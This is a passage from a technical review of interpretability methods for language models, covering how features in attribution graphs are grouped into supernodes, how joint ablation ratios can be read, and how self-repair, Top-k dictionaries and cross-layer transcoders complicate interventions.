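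*ADAG* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) automates the whole process, from tracing a graph to labelling its supernodes. The paper applies the method to the MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 (8B), though the method would also work with transcoder features. For every node and prompt, ADAG computes two lists of numbers, which together form the node's attribution profile. The input list shows how much of the node's activation traces back to each token of the prompt. The output list shows how much the node contributes to each of the five most likely next tokens.

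Both lists include indirect routes through other nodes. Labels, by contrast, are usually based on the text on which a node fires and the tokens it directly promotes. This evidence covers only the node's immediate surroundings, which is often not enough. Arora and colleagues found that the eight preceding tokens explain a neuron's activation well only in the first three layers.

To compare two nodes on a prompt, they take the cosine similarity of the input lists and that of the output lists, set negative values to zero, and combine the two by their harmonic mean, 2ab/(a + b). The harmonic mean is high only if both values are high:

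| Input similarity | Output similarity | Ordinary mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| 0.9 | −0.8 | 0.05 | 0 |

The last row describes two neurons that respond to the same word but push the answer in opposite directions. Grouping them would make their effects partly cancel, so the method is designed to keep them apart.

Arora and colleagues then average each pair's score over all prompts where both nodes appear in the pruned graph. They group the nodes with spectral clustering, which treats the scores as the strengths of links in a network and divides the network where the links are weak. A researcher has to choose the number of clusters.

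With 64 clusters on a set of prompts about state capitals, almost no pairs of neurons in the same cluster had wholly opposing effects, compared with 10.3 per cent of pairs when standard k-means was applied to the joined lists. The clusters were also much more even in size, but they were not sharply separated. Their silhouette score was only 0.19, on a scale from −1 to 1 where a high score means that members are much closer to their own cluster than to the next.

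Language models then write a description of each cluster, and another model uses it to predict the profiles. For eight groups that people had made by hand for the Dallas prompt, model-written descriptions of the inputs did about as well as an expert's (average correlations of 0.77 and 0.78). Model-written descriptions of the outputs did better than the expert's (0.81 and 0.65). This comparison tests only the descriptions, so it doesn't show whether the features were grouped well.

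The method can separate variables that are relevant to the same answer. Arora and colleagues also ran it on 10,000 addition problems with 256 clusters. For 18 + 24, it found one cluster that is active when the sum is near 42 or 140 and another that is active when the sum is even.

On the Dallas prompt, though, one cluster is labeled "Dallas Texas", while the hand-made groups for the same model separate the city from the state. In the larger model Qwen3 32B, one cluster is labeled "Austin Dallas capital". If these labels describe the members accurately, each cluster contains both a cause and its effect.

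Grouping by similarity score is likely to merge separate steps of a real circuit into one supernode. Suppose the token "Dallas" activates a Dallas neuron, which activates a Texas neuron, which promotes the output "Austin", and there are no other routes. Both neurons' activation then traces back entirely to the token "Dallas". All of the Dallas neuron's effect passes through the Texas neuron, so both affect the possible next tokens in the same proportions. The input and output cosines are therefore both 1, and so is their harmonic mean. Two Copenhagen neurons in an amplification chain would also score 1.

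Prompts about Houston wouldn't lower the score. The Dallas neuron is absent from those graphs, and the average covers only prompts on which both neurons appear. A question about Dallas's mayor might lower it, because the Dallas neuron could affect the answer without going through the Texas neuron.

The same averaging rule creates the opposite problem when a dictionary splits one concept into features for non-overlapping contexts. Two features that never appear in the same graph get a similarity of zero, even if they write the same variable to the same downstream components.

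### Grouping by the text that activates a feature

*Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (Cao, Do and Thai, 2026) compares features by the contexts in which they fire, rather than by tracing influence. For each feature, the method takes the token positions with the strongest activations, 500 in the main experiments, and weights each by its share of the total. Each position is represented by one long vector that joins the model's activations at all layers. The distance between two features is the Wasserstein distance, which is the least work needed to rearrange one set of weights into the other, where moving a weight w over a distance d takes w × d work.

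Suppose one feature has 0.7 of its weight on "Texas" and 0.3 on "Houston", and another has 0.4 on "Texas" and 0.6 on "Dallas". Suppose also that "Houston" and "Dallas" are 1 apart and "Texas" is 2 from each. Both features have at least 0.4 on "Texas", so that much weight can stay there. Moving the other 0.3 from "Texas" to "Dallas" adds 0.6 to the distance, and moving 0.3 from "Houston" to "Dallas" adds 0.3, for a total of 0.9. Two features can therefore be close without sharing any positions, as long as they fire on similar text.

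Multiplying all of a feature's activations by a constant doesn't change its distance to other features. This property suits amplification chains, because a later feature that fires in exact proportion to an earlier one is at distance zero from it. Cao and colleagues form supernodes by repeatedly merging the closest groups until a chosen number remains. They prove that a feature ends up in the right group if the error from limited data is less than half the gap between the best and the second-best group. The proof assumes that the right groups are those defined by similarity of context.

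The evaluation used circuits of sparse autoencoder features for 200 prompts, with 50 nodes divided into 5 supernodes or 200 nodes into 20. A language model wrote a caption for half of the features sampled from a supernode, then tried to distinguish the other half from an equal number of features from other supernodes. Random guessing would score about 0.5.

| Basis for grouping | Gemma 2 (2B), 50 nodes | GPT-2, 50 nodes | Gemma 2 (2B), 200 nodes | GPT-2, 200 nodes |
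|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activating contexts | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Cosine of writing directions | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.72 |
| Distance between scaled writing directions | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Captions, grouped by a language model | 0.58 | 0.65 | not run | not run |
| Influence of one feature on another | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.65 |

Grouping by activating contexts works best overall, but its advantage is modest and nearly disappears on GPT-2. More surprisingly, the last row shows that groups based on influence between features are hardly more recognisable than chance on Gemma, which suggests that features can influence each other without sharing much meaning.

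Cao and colleagues also used the distance to find a feature's counterpart in another layer, which is necessary for identifying an amplification chain. Between layers 12 and 13 of Gemma 2 (2B), a language model judged 59 per cent of the matches similar in meaning, compared with 20 per cent for matches based on the cosine of writing directions. Between layers 12 and 25, the figures fell to 34 and 10 per cent, though some late features may have no earlier counterpart. A feature's writing direction drifts from layer to layer, which may be one reason why clustering by writing direction didn't satisfy Ameisen and colleagues.

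A supernode found in one circuit may reflect a quirk of that prompt. Cao and colleagues therefore applied the grouping to many circuits for the same kind of task and looked for features that were repeatedly placed in the same supernode. For text that continues a numbered sequence, they found one set of features that detects opening brackets and another that recognises a repeated pattern. Consistency across prompts is stronger evidence that the features in a set represent the same variable, but the method doesn't check whether later features respond to them in the same way.

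Ordinary text rarely separates two variables that nearly always occur together. According to the summary in Patel, Zhang and Hu's *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026), Birardi and Paulo's "probe prompting" addresses this by having a language model write test prompts related to the original question, then grouping features by their activations on those prompts. A test prompt about Houston should activate a Texas feature but not a Dallas feature, and one about the governor of Texas should activate "the state is Texas" but not "the capital is Austin". How well this works depends on the prompts. If they all mention Dallas, the Dallas and Texas features may respond identically. Absorption also complicates the grouping, because a merged feature that fires only on Dallas will look different from the general Texas feature, even though it carries the Texas signal.

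### Grouping by description

Patel and colleagues take the simplest approach and have a language model group features using written descriptions of them. They use graphs of Gemma 2 (2B) with per-layer transcoders. GPT-5 mini first describes each feature from five text examples and the output tokens the feature promotes or suppresses. It then proposes groups for the 50 most influential features, assigns the rest in batches of 50, merges equivalent groups and drops irrelevant ones. This costs a few cents for a graph of about 80 nodes and about 60 cents for one of 585. Annotating a graph by hand can take a researcher one to two hours.

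Under its instructions, the model must keep features that represent a concept separate from features that promote saying it, and keep features that suppress it separate from both. This safeguard should prevent the model from grouping "Texas" with "say Texas", which it could easily do because the wording is similar. But the model doesn't see the features' layers, their token positions or the edges between them.

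Patel and colleagues compared the results with human annotations of 15 graphs. In one test, a language model reads a description of a supernode and picks which one of ten feature descriptions belongs to a member. In the other, it picks which five of ten text excerpts activate a member.

| Grouping | Member identified | Excerpts identified | Features per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 66.6% | 81.8% | 4.9 |
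| Language model, top 50 features | 80.8% | 81.7% | 4.0 |
| Language model, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% | 26.4 |
| Random | 22.1% | 54.7% | not given |

They also tested 100 questions about capitals, 50 with a US state as the intermediate step and 50 with a country. The method found a supernode for the intermediate step in 97 of the graphs. In two of the other three, people found suitable features that the model had left ungrouped, and the third had no suitable features.

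That result is good evidence that graphs of such prompts usually contain features for the state or country, and that an automated search can find them. It is weaker evidence about the number of steps. Patel and colleagues counted a success when a supernode's label matched the name of the state or country, so a group that promotes saying "Texas" would count, as would one that represents Texas. A matching label also doesn't show that every member comes between the city and the capital, which depends on the edges. Separate interventions did show that the groups affect the answer.

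A description such as "digits in numeric text" can be correct for a lookup feature and still omit what the feature computes. Patel and colleagues ran the method on about 200 addition problems, for which earlier work had found separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the sum. Only 12 of the 1,885 supernodes had a label that named any arithmetic mechanism. About two thirds of the labels referred to surface tokens such as particular digits or the plus sign, and most of the others referred to saying a number.

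### From "these belong together" to "this is one variable"

Similar meanings are most misleading when one concept leads to a closely related one. In the Dallas graph, Patel and colleagues describe a "Texas (state)" feature that fires on mentions of Texas and on the names of Texan cities and counties, and a "Dallas (city)" feature that fires mostly on Dallas but also weakly on Texas and its counties. Suppose an early feature represents Dallas as a Texan city, and a later feature that depends on it represents "the state is Texas". The two have similar descriptions, fire on similar text and promote the same answer, and the earlier one promotes the later. All the grounds for grouping them apply, even if the later feature does something new.

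Grouping features by similar edges causes a different error. In the preeclampsia example, a researcher who looked only at outgoing edges would put the features for pregnancy, headache and the other findings in one group and could reasonably label it "symptoms", even though the group would contain several variables. In the tiny network for parallel evidence, the two features' outgoing edges have a cosine of 1, the same as for split copies.

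The interpretability scores don't reveal either error. In Patel and colleagues' tests, the wrong options come from features that belong to no group. The judge never has to tell a member of the Texas group from a member of the Dallas group, so merging the two needn't lower the score. Larger groups may make the test easier, because fewer related features remain outside to serve as wrong options. This could partly explain the 93 per cent for groups of 26 features. Cao and colleagues take the wrong options from other supernodes, but merging two similar groups removes the most confusing options there as well. The clearest warning comes from the addition supernodes, which scored 87 per cent on identifying a member. Patel and colleagues conclude that such scores measure whether a group is coherent, not whether it reveals meaningful structure.

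How far a similarity measure can distinguish the four structures depends on the information it uses:

| Basis for grouping | Separates split copies from parallel evidence? | Separates an amplification chain from a sequence of steps? |
|---|---|---|
| Outgoing edges | No, if the evidence has the same targets | Only if the sequence has no shortcut |
| Attribution profiles | If the evidence comes from different tokens or favours different outputs | No, if all influence follows one path |
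| Activating contexts | If the evidence occurs in different texts | If the variables occur in different texts |
| Responses to test prompts | If a prompt contains one piece of evidence alone | If a prompt activates one variable alone |
| Descriptions | If the descriptions differ | If the descriptions differ |

The entry for outgoing edges comes from the tiny networks. The outgoing edges of F and G have a cosine similarity of 0.71 in the amplification chain, where both features feed the target, and 0 in the sequence of steps, where only G does. Adding a direct edge from F to the target in the sequence of steps removes this difference.

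The measures that use contexts or test prompts can also make the opposite error and separate real copies. A method that compares contexts could put the three "Digital" features in different groups, even though they all supply the same D on the acronym prompt.

None of these scores shows whether two features are in series or in parallel, but the original graph does. Before merging two nodes, a researcher can check the graph for an edge between them. If the later node gets much of its input from the earlier one, as t₂ does from t₁, keeping them separate lets the researcher test whether they are separate steps in a circuit.

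## What ablating features singly and together shows

When two connected nodes F and G both contribute to a later node T, the most direct way to study their relationship is to ablate them by setting F to zero, then G, then both, and running the rest of the model each time. If removing both does little more than removing one, the features are often not redundant, as some simple arithmetic shows.

Let y be any number that depends on the features, such as T's pre-activation or the difference between the scores of two possible answers. The single effect E(F) is the drop in y when F alone is zero, and the joint effect E(FG) is the drop when both are zero. The additivity ratio compares them:

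R = |E(FG)| / (|E(F)| + |E(G)|)

Effects are additive if R is 1, subadditive if it is lower and superadditive if it is higher. R is useful only when the single effects have the same sign. Suppose F adds 1 to y and G subtracts 0.6. Removing both lowers y by 0.4, which is the sum of 1 and −0.6, so the effects are additive, but R is 0.4/(1 + 0.6) = 0.25.

### How one pair of copies can give very different ratios

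If F and G are split copies, the ratio depends on how the target responds to their total, as three simple readers show:

| Reader's output | Contributions | Both present | One removed | Both removed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sum | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| min(1, sum) | 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | infinite |
| max(0, sum − 0.6) | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The linear reader loses half its output for each copy ablated. The saturating reader needs only one copy, so ablating either one has no effect, and ablating both removes all the output. The thresholded reader needs both copies, so ablating either one removes all the output.

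Copies can also produce values in between. If the threshold is t, with t between 0 and 0.5, the ratio is 1 − t. If each copy contributes 0.9 to the saturating reader, each single effect is 0.1 and the joint effect is 1, so the ratio is 1/0.2 = 5. A pair of copies can therefore give any ratio from 0.5 upwards. If removing a second feature never restores any of the output, the joint effect is at least as large as either single effect, so the ratio can't fall below 0.5. For three features, the same reasoning gives a minimum of one third.

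### AND gates and chains give the same ratios

Two features can give a ratio of 0.5 without being copies. Suppose F means "the question asks for a capital" and G means "the state is Texas", each contributes 1, and the target outputs max(0, sum − 1). The target activates only when both features are present, so this is an AND gate. Ablating either feature or both lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the ratio is 0.5. The target has the same form as the thresholded reader in the table. The circuit is an AND gate rather than a pair of copies because its inputs carry different variables, and no ablation measures whether they do.

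Features in series also give subadditive effects, even if every part of the network is linear. In the tiny amplification chain from earlier, T receives 1.0 from F and 0.5 from G, both along u. Removing G lowers T's input by 0.5. Removing F also turns off G, so it lowers the input by the full 1.5, the same as removing both. The ratio is therefore 1.5/(0.5 + 1.5) = 0.75. In the tiny sequence of steps, where T depends entirely on G and G entirely on F, every ablation lowers T's input by 1, so the ratio is 0.5.

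If G in the amplification chain writes 0.5w instead of 0.5u, where w is a new variable, and T reads u + w, the chain becomes a sequence of steps with a shortcut, like the Dallas circuit.

| Structure | F removed | G removed | Both removed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND gate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Sequence of steps | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Amplification chain | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Sequence of steps with a shortcut | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 |

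The last two rows are identical, though one circuit repeats a variable and the other computes a new one.

A researcher can distinguish the AND gate from the sequence of steps by also recording G's pre-activation, which ablating F reduces to zero in the sequence but leaves unchanged in the AND gate. With this measurement, joint ablation can show whether the target depends on each feature and whether the features are in series or in parallel, but not whether they carry the same variable. Ablating F lowers G's pre-activation from 1 to 0 in both the amplification chain and the sequence with a shortcut. Split copies with a linear reader also give the same numbers as two separate pieces of evidence of equal size.

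### The Geneformer experiments

Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene-activity profiles from about 100 million single cells, provides an example of the problem. Results from Geneformer aren't evidence about language models, but researchers can train sparse autoencoders on it and ablate their features in the same way.

*Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (Kendiukhov, 2026) tests triplets of features, one each from layers 0, 5 and 11. Seven triplets combine features linked to the same biological pathway, such as cell division, and one combines two pathways. For each triplet, Kendiukhov ablated each feature alone, each pair and all three together on 200 cells, and measured the effect on features in layer 17. The additivity ratio averaged 0.59 for the same-pathway triplets. The companion study, *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct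 Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026), had found a median of 0.74 for same-pathway pairs. Of 5,000 cases in which a triplet had a significant effect on a layer-17 feature, 94.1 per cent were subadditive, 5.8 per cent were additive and 7 cases (0.14 per cent) were superadditive.

Three of Kendiukhov's conclusions do not follow from the ratios: that features of a pathway carry redundant copies of the same information, that this redundancy increases as more features are removed, and that the model has no logic gates requiring several features at once.

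AND gates are subadditive under ablation, so the lack of superadditive cases doesn't rule them out. If a target needs all three features, removing any one of them does as much damage as removing all three, and the ratio is one third. Interchangeable backups would produce superadditivity, as with the saturating reader. If anything, its near absence counts against the strongest kind of redundancy.

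A serial arrangement would also explain the measured ratios, since the three features of a triplet come from successive depths. Suppose F, G and H form an amplification chain in which G and H each add half of what they read. F writes 1, G adds 0.5 and H adds 0.75, so T receives 2.25. Removing F lowers T's input by 2.25, while removing G or H alone lowers it by 0.75. The triplet's ratio is therefore 2.25/3.75 = 0.60, and its three pairs average 0.78. Both values are close to the measured ones, and neither would change if G and H wrote new variables that T also reads.

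The chain also explains why removing the third feature did little once the other two were gone, because the last feature in a chain has nothing left to pass on after the first has been zeroed. Kendiukhov takes the small effect to mean that two features already capture most of a pathway's information.

Overlap between pairs is more than enough to explain why the ratio falls from 0.74 for pairs to 0.59 for triplets, so the fall doesn't show deepening redundancy either. If three features each have an effect of 1, a ratio of 0.74 gives each pair a joint effect of 1.48, so the two effects overlap by 0.52. Subtracting the three overlaps from 3 leaves 1.44, which would give the triplet a ratio of 0.48, lower than the measured 0.59.

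The effect measure may also lower the published ratios. Kendiukhov reports effects as Cohen's d, an average change divided by a standard deviation. If this is the standard deviation of the changes from cell to cell, d doesn't add up even when the changes do. Two unrelated effects of equal size together have twice the average change but only √2 times the spread, so their combined d is 1/√2 = 0.71 of the sum of their separate d values. For three, the ratio is 1/√3 = 0.58. Features with no overlap could therefore produce ratios close to the published ones. If d instead divides by the natural variation in the target's activation, this problem largely disappears. Reporting the unstandardised changes would show whether the measure lowers the ratios.

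The triplet that mixed two pathways, DNA repair and cell division, had a ratio of 0.56, slightly lower than the same-pathway average. If shared content caused the subadditivity, the mixed triplet's ratio should have been closer to 1, though one triplet is a small sample. The experiments show that the effects, as measured, are not independent, but they don't show why.

### Joint ablations in language models

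Joint ablations in language models have mostly tested whether a set of features matters, rather than how its members relate. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) tests features from layer 12 of Gemma 2 (2B) on tasks that include copying a word from earlier in the prompt and applying a rule stated there. Removing one set of nine features reduced accuracy from 100 to 18.4 per cent. As controls, the researchers removed 20 random sets with similar activation frequency and strength, and accuracy averaged 93.6 per cent.

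The control rules out the possibility that removing any nine comparable features would break the task. It doesn't show whether the original nine all carry the same variable or each carry a different one, because removing them would impair the task just as badly if each were a necessary part of a circuit.

Hoang and colleagues use the full reconstruction as the baseline and compare it with a reconstruction that lacks one feature, because comparing the original model with the reduced reconstruction would mix the effect of the ablation with the reconstruction error. The Geneformer studies and several others also avoid this problem by subtracting only the feature's own contribution from the original activation.

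The choice of baseline affects the ratio of the joint effect to the sum of the single effects. Suppose two features have additive effects of 0.2 each, and replacing the activation with its reconstruction adds another 0.3. Measured against the original model, each single effect is 0.5 and the joint effect is 0.7. The ratio is 0.7 instead of 1, because the sum of the single effects includes the reconstruction error twice and the joint effect includes it once.

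*Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (Ma, Mei and Sala, 2026) measures how closely the effects of removing features add up. For each prompt, Ma and colleagues took the 16 most active features at one layer and token position in Gemma 3 (4B), Mistral 7B or Llama 3.1 (8B). They removed 384 random subsets of these features, out of 65,536 possible, and recorded the effect on one of six behaviours, such as choosing the verb form that agrees with the subject. They then fitted a model that sums a fixed effect for each feature, and tested it on subsets left out of the fit.

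At the layers used for the main comparison, the additive model left a median of 1.5 to 8.2 per cent of the variance unexplained, depending on the model and behaviour. This close fit is partly specific to the dictionary's features. When the researchers mixed the same 16 contributions into new random combinations with the same total, the unexplained share was higher in all 18 settings, rising from 2.2 to 12.0 per cent for verb agreement in Mistral, for example.

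Ablation effects were usually less additive at earlier layers. For factual questions in Mistral, the unexplained share was 27 per cent at layer 8 and 5.5 per cent at layer 24, probably in part because fewer nonlinear layers remain after layer 24. On a copying task in Llama, however, the share rose with depth, from 20 to 26 per cent. Removing only half of each contribution lowered the unexplained share in eight of the nine settings tested, as expected if small changes keep the later layers nearly linear.

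These results make it reasonable to expect a ratio near 1 for features in the same late layer. Split copies and parallel evidence both give a ratio of 1 with a linear reader, so the results don't help tell them apart. The experiment also contains no chains, because all 16 features come from one layer.

The unexplained share also does not show the direction of an interaction. Suppose there are two features and each of the four possible subsets has equal weight. If either feature is enough, the output is 0 with neither feature present and 1 with one or both. If the target needs both, the output is 1 with both present and 0 otherwise. In either case, the best additive model misses every output by 0.25, which leaves one third of the variance unexplained. Only the sign of the interaction, E(FG) − E(F) − E(G), distinguishes the two cases. The interaction is 1 when either feature is enough and −1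 when both are needed.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studies connections between attention heads and MLPs in GPT-2 small, not dictionary features. The model's task is to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". The researchers sorted the connections by corrupting them in a normal run and restoring them in a corrupted run. Corrupting one input of an AND gate changes the output, but restoring one alone doesn't help. For an OR gate, where either input is enough, restoring one input helps, but corrupting one alone doesn't change the output. When the inputs add up, both corrupting one and restoring one have an effect.

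Chen and colleagues then removed one or two connections into the same component. Removing two inputs from an AND gate did about as much damage as removing one. Removing one input from an OR gate did very little damage, and for additive inputs, removing two did clearly more damage than removing one. They also compared the connections with an earlier map of this circuit and found that the inputs to OR gates almost all came from heads with the same function, while the inputs to AND gates typically came from heads with different functions.

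In this circuit, superadditivity is a sign of duplicated work. But this association was found in one well-studied task, and the evidence about content comes from the earlier map, which other experiments had established.

### Later layers can compensate for a removed part

These measurements assume that the rest of the model responds to an ablation in a simple way. In *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023), ablating one attention layer caused another to make up for part of the loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) extended the finding to individual attention heads on ordinary text, where the compensation was imperfect and noisy. A feature can therefore be important even if ablating it alone has only a small effect, because later layers may replace its contribution.

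*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this can hide. In the same GPT-2 circuit, three attention heads copy the correct name to the output. Removing all three lowered the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the individual effects would predict.

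To check that the backups were responsible, Gong and colleagues removed the three main heads again while holding the backups at their normal outputs. The preference fell by a further 0.57. As a control, they also selected, from 5,000 random sets of three heads, the 16 that best matched the main heads in the damage they caused, the overall change in the output and their depth. They then ranked the other heads by how much more important each became once a set was removed. This ranking separated the backups from other heads with a score of 0.94 when the main heads were removed, but an average of only 0.40 for the matched sets, where 0.5 is chance, so the backups were responding to the loss of these particular heads and not to damage in general.

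Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that most of the apparent repair by such backups was already present before the ablation, rather than triggered by it. They asked four language models whether factual statements were true or false and found one or two neurons per model that carried just over half of the effect on the answer. They then gradually moved each neuron's activation from its value on a true statement to its value on the matching false one, instead of deleting the neuron. Of 81 later components that the neurons could influence, 68 responded, almost linearly. Fifty-two of them worked against the neurons, contributing more to the correct answer as the neurons' signal weakened.

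Such a standing link is enough to produce superadditivity. Suppose A contributes 1 and B contributes 1 − 0.8A, which is 0.2 in the intact model, for a total of 1.2. When A is removed, B rises to 1, so the total falls by only 0.2. Removing B also lowers the total by 0.2, and removing both lowers it by 1.2. The ratio of the joint effect to the sum of the single effects is therefore 3, although nothing in the network saturates or switches on. If the tested set is instead two split copies upstream of B, without B itself, B offsets the same fraction of every effect, so the copies look less important than they are but the ratio remains 1.

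Ahmad and colleagues also point out that zero isn't a neutral value. If a neuron has activation 5 on true statements and 3 on false ones, the midpoint is 4. Setting it to 3 reverses the signal, and setting it to 0 moves it four times as far from the midpoint. The responses were linear only between the two natural values and levelled off further out. This objection is weaker for dictionary features, which are zero on most text. Even so, the model may rarely encounter a state in which one Texas feature is missing but all the features that normally accompany it are active.

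The study covers a single true-or-false task, so it doesn't establish that all self-repair works this way. Ahmad and colleagues did test the GPT-2 circuit, where seven of the ten heads they could study followed the same pattern. Whichever account is right, a superadditive ratio may reflect how later layers respond to the ablation rather than how the ablated features share a function.

### Features can enter or leave when others change

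The dictionary can distort the result if a researcher measures an ablation by its effect on later features. In a Top-k dictionary, a feature just below the cutoff is absent from the graph, but a slight change can bring it in at almost full strength and push another feature out.

In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) tested five pairs of public autoencoders on adjacent layers of small Pythia models. Each autoencoder selects 16 or 32 of 32,768 features at each position. Zeroing one feature changed the next layer's selection in 74 to 89 per cent of cases, depending on the pair. Features that entered or left the selection accounted for 73 to 84 per cent of the squared change in activations. In a pair of autoencoders without a cutoff, which keep every positive value, features that crossed zero accounted for only 5 per cent.

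A sudden drop in a feature's activation can make ablation effects subadditive, meaning that the joint effect is smaller than the sum of the single effects. Suppose two later features, X and Y, have pre-activations of 1.0 and 0.9, and only the stronger one stays active. Ablating either of two earlier features, F or G, lowers X's pre-activation by 0.15 to 0.85, which is below Y's, so X's activation drops from 1 to 0. Ablating both can't lower it any further. Measured by X's activation, the ratio of the joint effect to the sum of the single effects is therefore 0.5. Measured by X's pre-activation, the single effects are 0.15 each and the joint effect is 0.30, so the ratio is 1.

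An ordinary attribution graph can't predict these changes, because it holds the set of selected features fixed. Li's alternative, the "margin graph", adds the predicted change to every later feature's pre-activation and then selects the top k again. For one pair of autoencoders on Pythia-70M, this reduced the median error in the predicted activation changes from 0.739 to 0.121, where 1 is the error from predicting no change.

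Better predictions of the features didn't lead to better predictions of the output. Li inserted the predicted features into the model to forecast how each ablation would change the model's preference for the correct verb form. The average error was 0.146 with the ordinary graph and 0.285 with the margin graph, compared with 0.237 when predicting no change.

The reason is that entering and leaving features exaggerate the change in the model's activation. Together they described a change 1.25 to 1.72 times as large as the actual one. In the real model, a shift in the autoencoder's reconstruction error cancels the excess, but the test held that error fixed. So a feature that appears after an ablation may reflect only a change in how the autoencoder represents the activation. Li tested the output on one task and one pair of autoencoders, and the result may not hold for transcoders, many of which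 use a fixed threshold for each feature instead of a shared cutoff.

The margin graph is also less reliable when several features change together. On autoencoders that Li trained, its error rose from 0.287 for two ablated features to 0.458 for sixteen. Running the model again is simpler for small numbers of ablations. Exact recomputation took 2.9 milliseconds for 48 ablations on a graphics processor, compared with 10.3 milliseconds for the margin graph.

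Single ablations can also overstate a feature's importance when they disrupt cancellation between features. In the middle layers of many models, a few enormous values put most of the variance in one direction. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that dictionaries often build this direction from dozens of features whose other components cancel. For example, one feature might write (1, 0.5) and another (1, −0.5), which add up to (2, 0). Removing one leaves a component of 0.5 or −0.5 that the model doesn't normally have, whereas removing both leaves none. If that stray component causes most of the ablation's effect, each feature looks important on its own and the pair looks strongly subadditive.

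These features made up about 1 per cent of each dictionary in use but accounted for 2 to 66 times their proportional share of the total ablation effect across ten models. In four models, Delisle and Tan removed only the cancelling components of the most important features and reproduced 88 to 100 per cent of the average damage. A dictionary's most important features by single ablation may therefore include many that matter only because they cancel one another.

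### A protocol for joint ablation

The following procedure avoids most of these problems.

1. Before ablating anything, choose the group of features, the later target and the output to measure. For the output, use a difference between the scores of two answers rather than a probability, which saturates near 0 and 1.
2. Remove a feature by subtracting its own contribution from the model's original activation. For a cross-layer feature, do this at every layer it writes to.
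3. Run every subset. Two features need 4 runs including the intact model, three need 8, and ten need 1,024. For larger groups, sample subsets and fit single and pairwise effects, as Ma and colleagues did.
4. In every run, record the signed change in the output, in the target's pre-activation and in the pre-activation of each feature in the group.
5. Repeat the runs with half of each contribution removed. If the ratio changes a lot, it depends on a threshold, saturation or a change in the selection.
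6. Compare the results with those for random groups from the same layers, matched for how often and how strongly the features fire and, if possible, for the damage they cause.

The pre-activations in the fourth step do most of the work of separating series from parallel. A target's pre-activation doesn't include its own threshold or saturation. If the features feed the target directly and normalisation barely changes, parallel features have a ratio close to 1 there. For the pair of copies with a thresholded reader, the ratio is 0.5 at the reader's output and 1 at its pre-activation. If the ratio at the pre-activation is clearly below 1, the features may be in series, and the later feature's own pre-activation can confirm it:

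| Structure | Does ablating F change G's pre-activation? | Ratio at T's pre-activation |
|---|---|---|
| Split copies | No | 1 |
| Parallel evidence | No | 1 |
| Amplification chain | Yes | 0.75 |
| Sequence of steps | Yes | 0.5 |
| Sequence of steps with a shortcut | Yes | 0.75 |

These values come from the tiny networks, and the 0.75 depends on how much G adds. If G added as much as F, the amplification chain and the sequence with a shortcut would both have a ratio of 2/3. In a real model, other layers between the features and the target can also make the response nonlinear, so the ratio for a parallel pair may not be exactly 1.

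A ratio of 0.5 at the pre-activation, with G falling to zero when F is removed, shows that all of F's influence on the target passes through G. That rules out the usual amplification chain, in which F also writes directly to the target. But G may not compute anything new, because it could relay the same variable in a different direction. To find out, a researcher has to change the variable's value instead of deleting it, for instance by steering features to negative values or substituting another state for Texas. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) examines a separate question in image models, whether an ablation has the same effect when carried over to a second dictionary.

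Matched controls should have the same number of features as the group being tested, drawn from the same layers. Ablating features at different depths often has subadditive effects because the later features depend on the earlier ones, so controls for a group from layers 0, 5 and 11 should also come from those three layers. In the Geneformer study, random triplets matched by layer would have shown whether a ratio of 0.59 has anything to do with sharing a pathway.

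## Steering, substitution and cutting the link between layers

A researcher can intervene without deleting a variable by steering a feature to a different strength, replacing its activation with one from another prompt, or blocking the connection between two features while leaving both in place. Even the simplest of these changes is easy to get wrong with cross-layer transcoders.

### Changing a feature that writes to several layers

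Ameisen and colleagues warn that changing a cross-layer feature by adjusting the residual stream at every layer it writes to can count the feature's effect twice, because in the real model the later writes may depend on the earlier ones.

Suppose the layer-1 MLP writes a Copenhagen signal at strength 1.0, and the layer-2 MLP reads that signal and adds another 0.5. A cross-layer transcoder can represent both with one feature that writes 1.0 at layer 1 and 0.5 at layer 2. To remove the feature, a researcher subtracts 1.0 at layer 1. The stream now contains no Copenhagen signal, so the real layer-2 MLP adds nothing. But the researcher also subtracts the feature's 0.5 at layer 2, so the signal ends at −0.5 instead of 0. The excess can compound over many layers.

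Ameisen and colleagues use a method called constrained patching, which avoids the problem:

1. Run the model on the unchanged prompt and record its attention patterns and MLP outputs.
2. Choose a range of layers. At each one, take the recorded MLP output and add the change in the feature's activation times the vector the feature writes there.
3. Run the model again with the MLP outputs in the range fixed at these values. After the last layer of the range, the MLPs compute freely, while the attention patterns stay as recorded.

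In the example, the recorded outputs of 1.0 and 0.5 both become 0, and so does the total.

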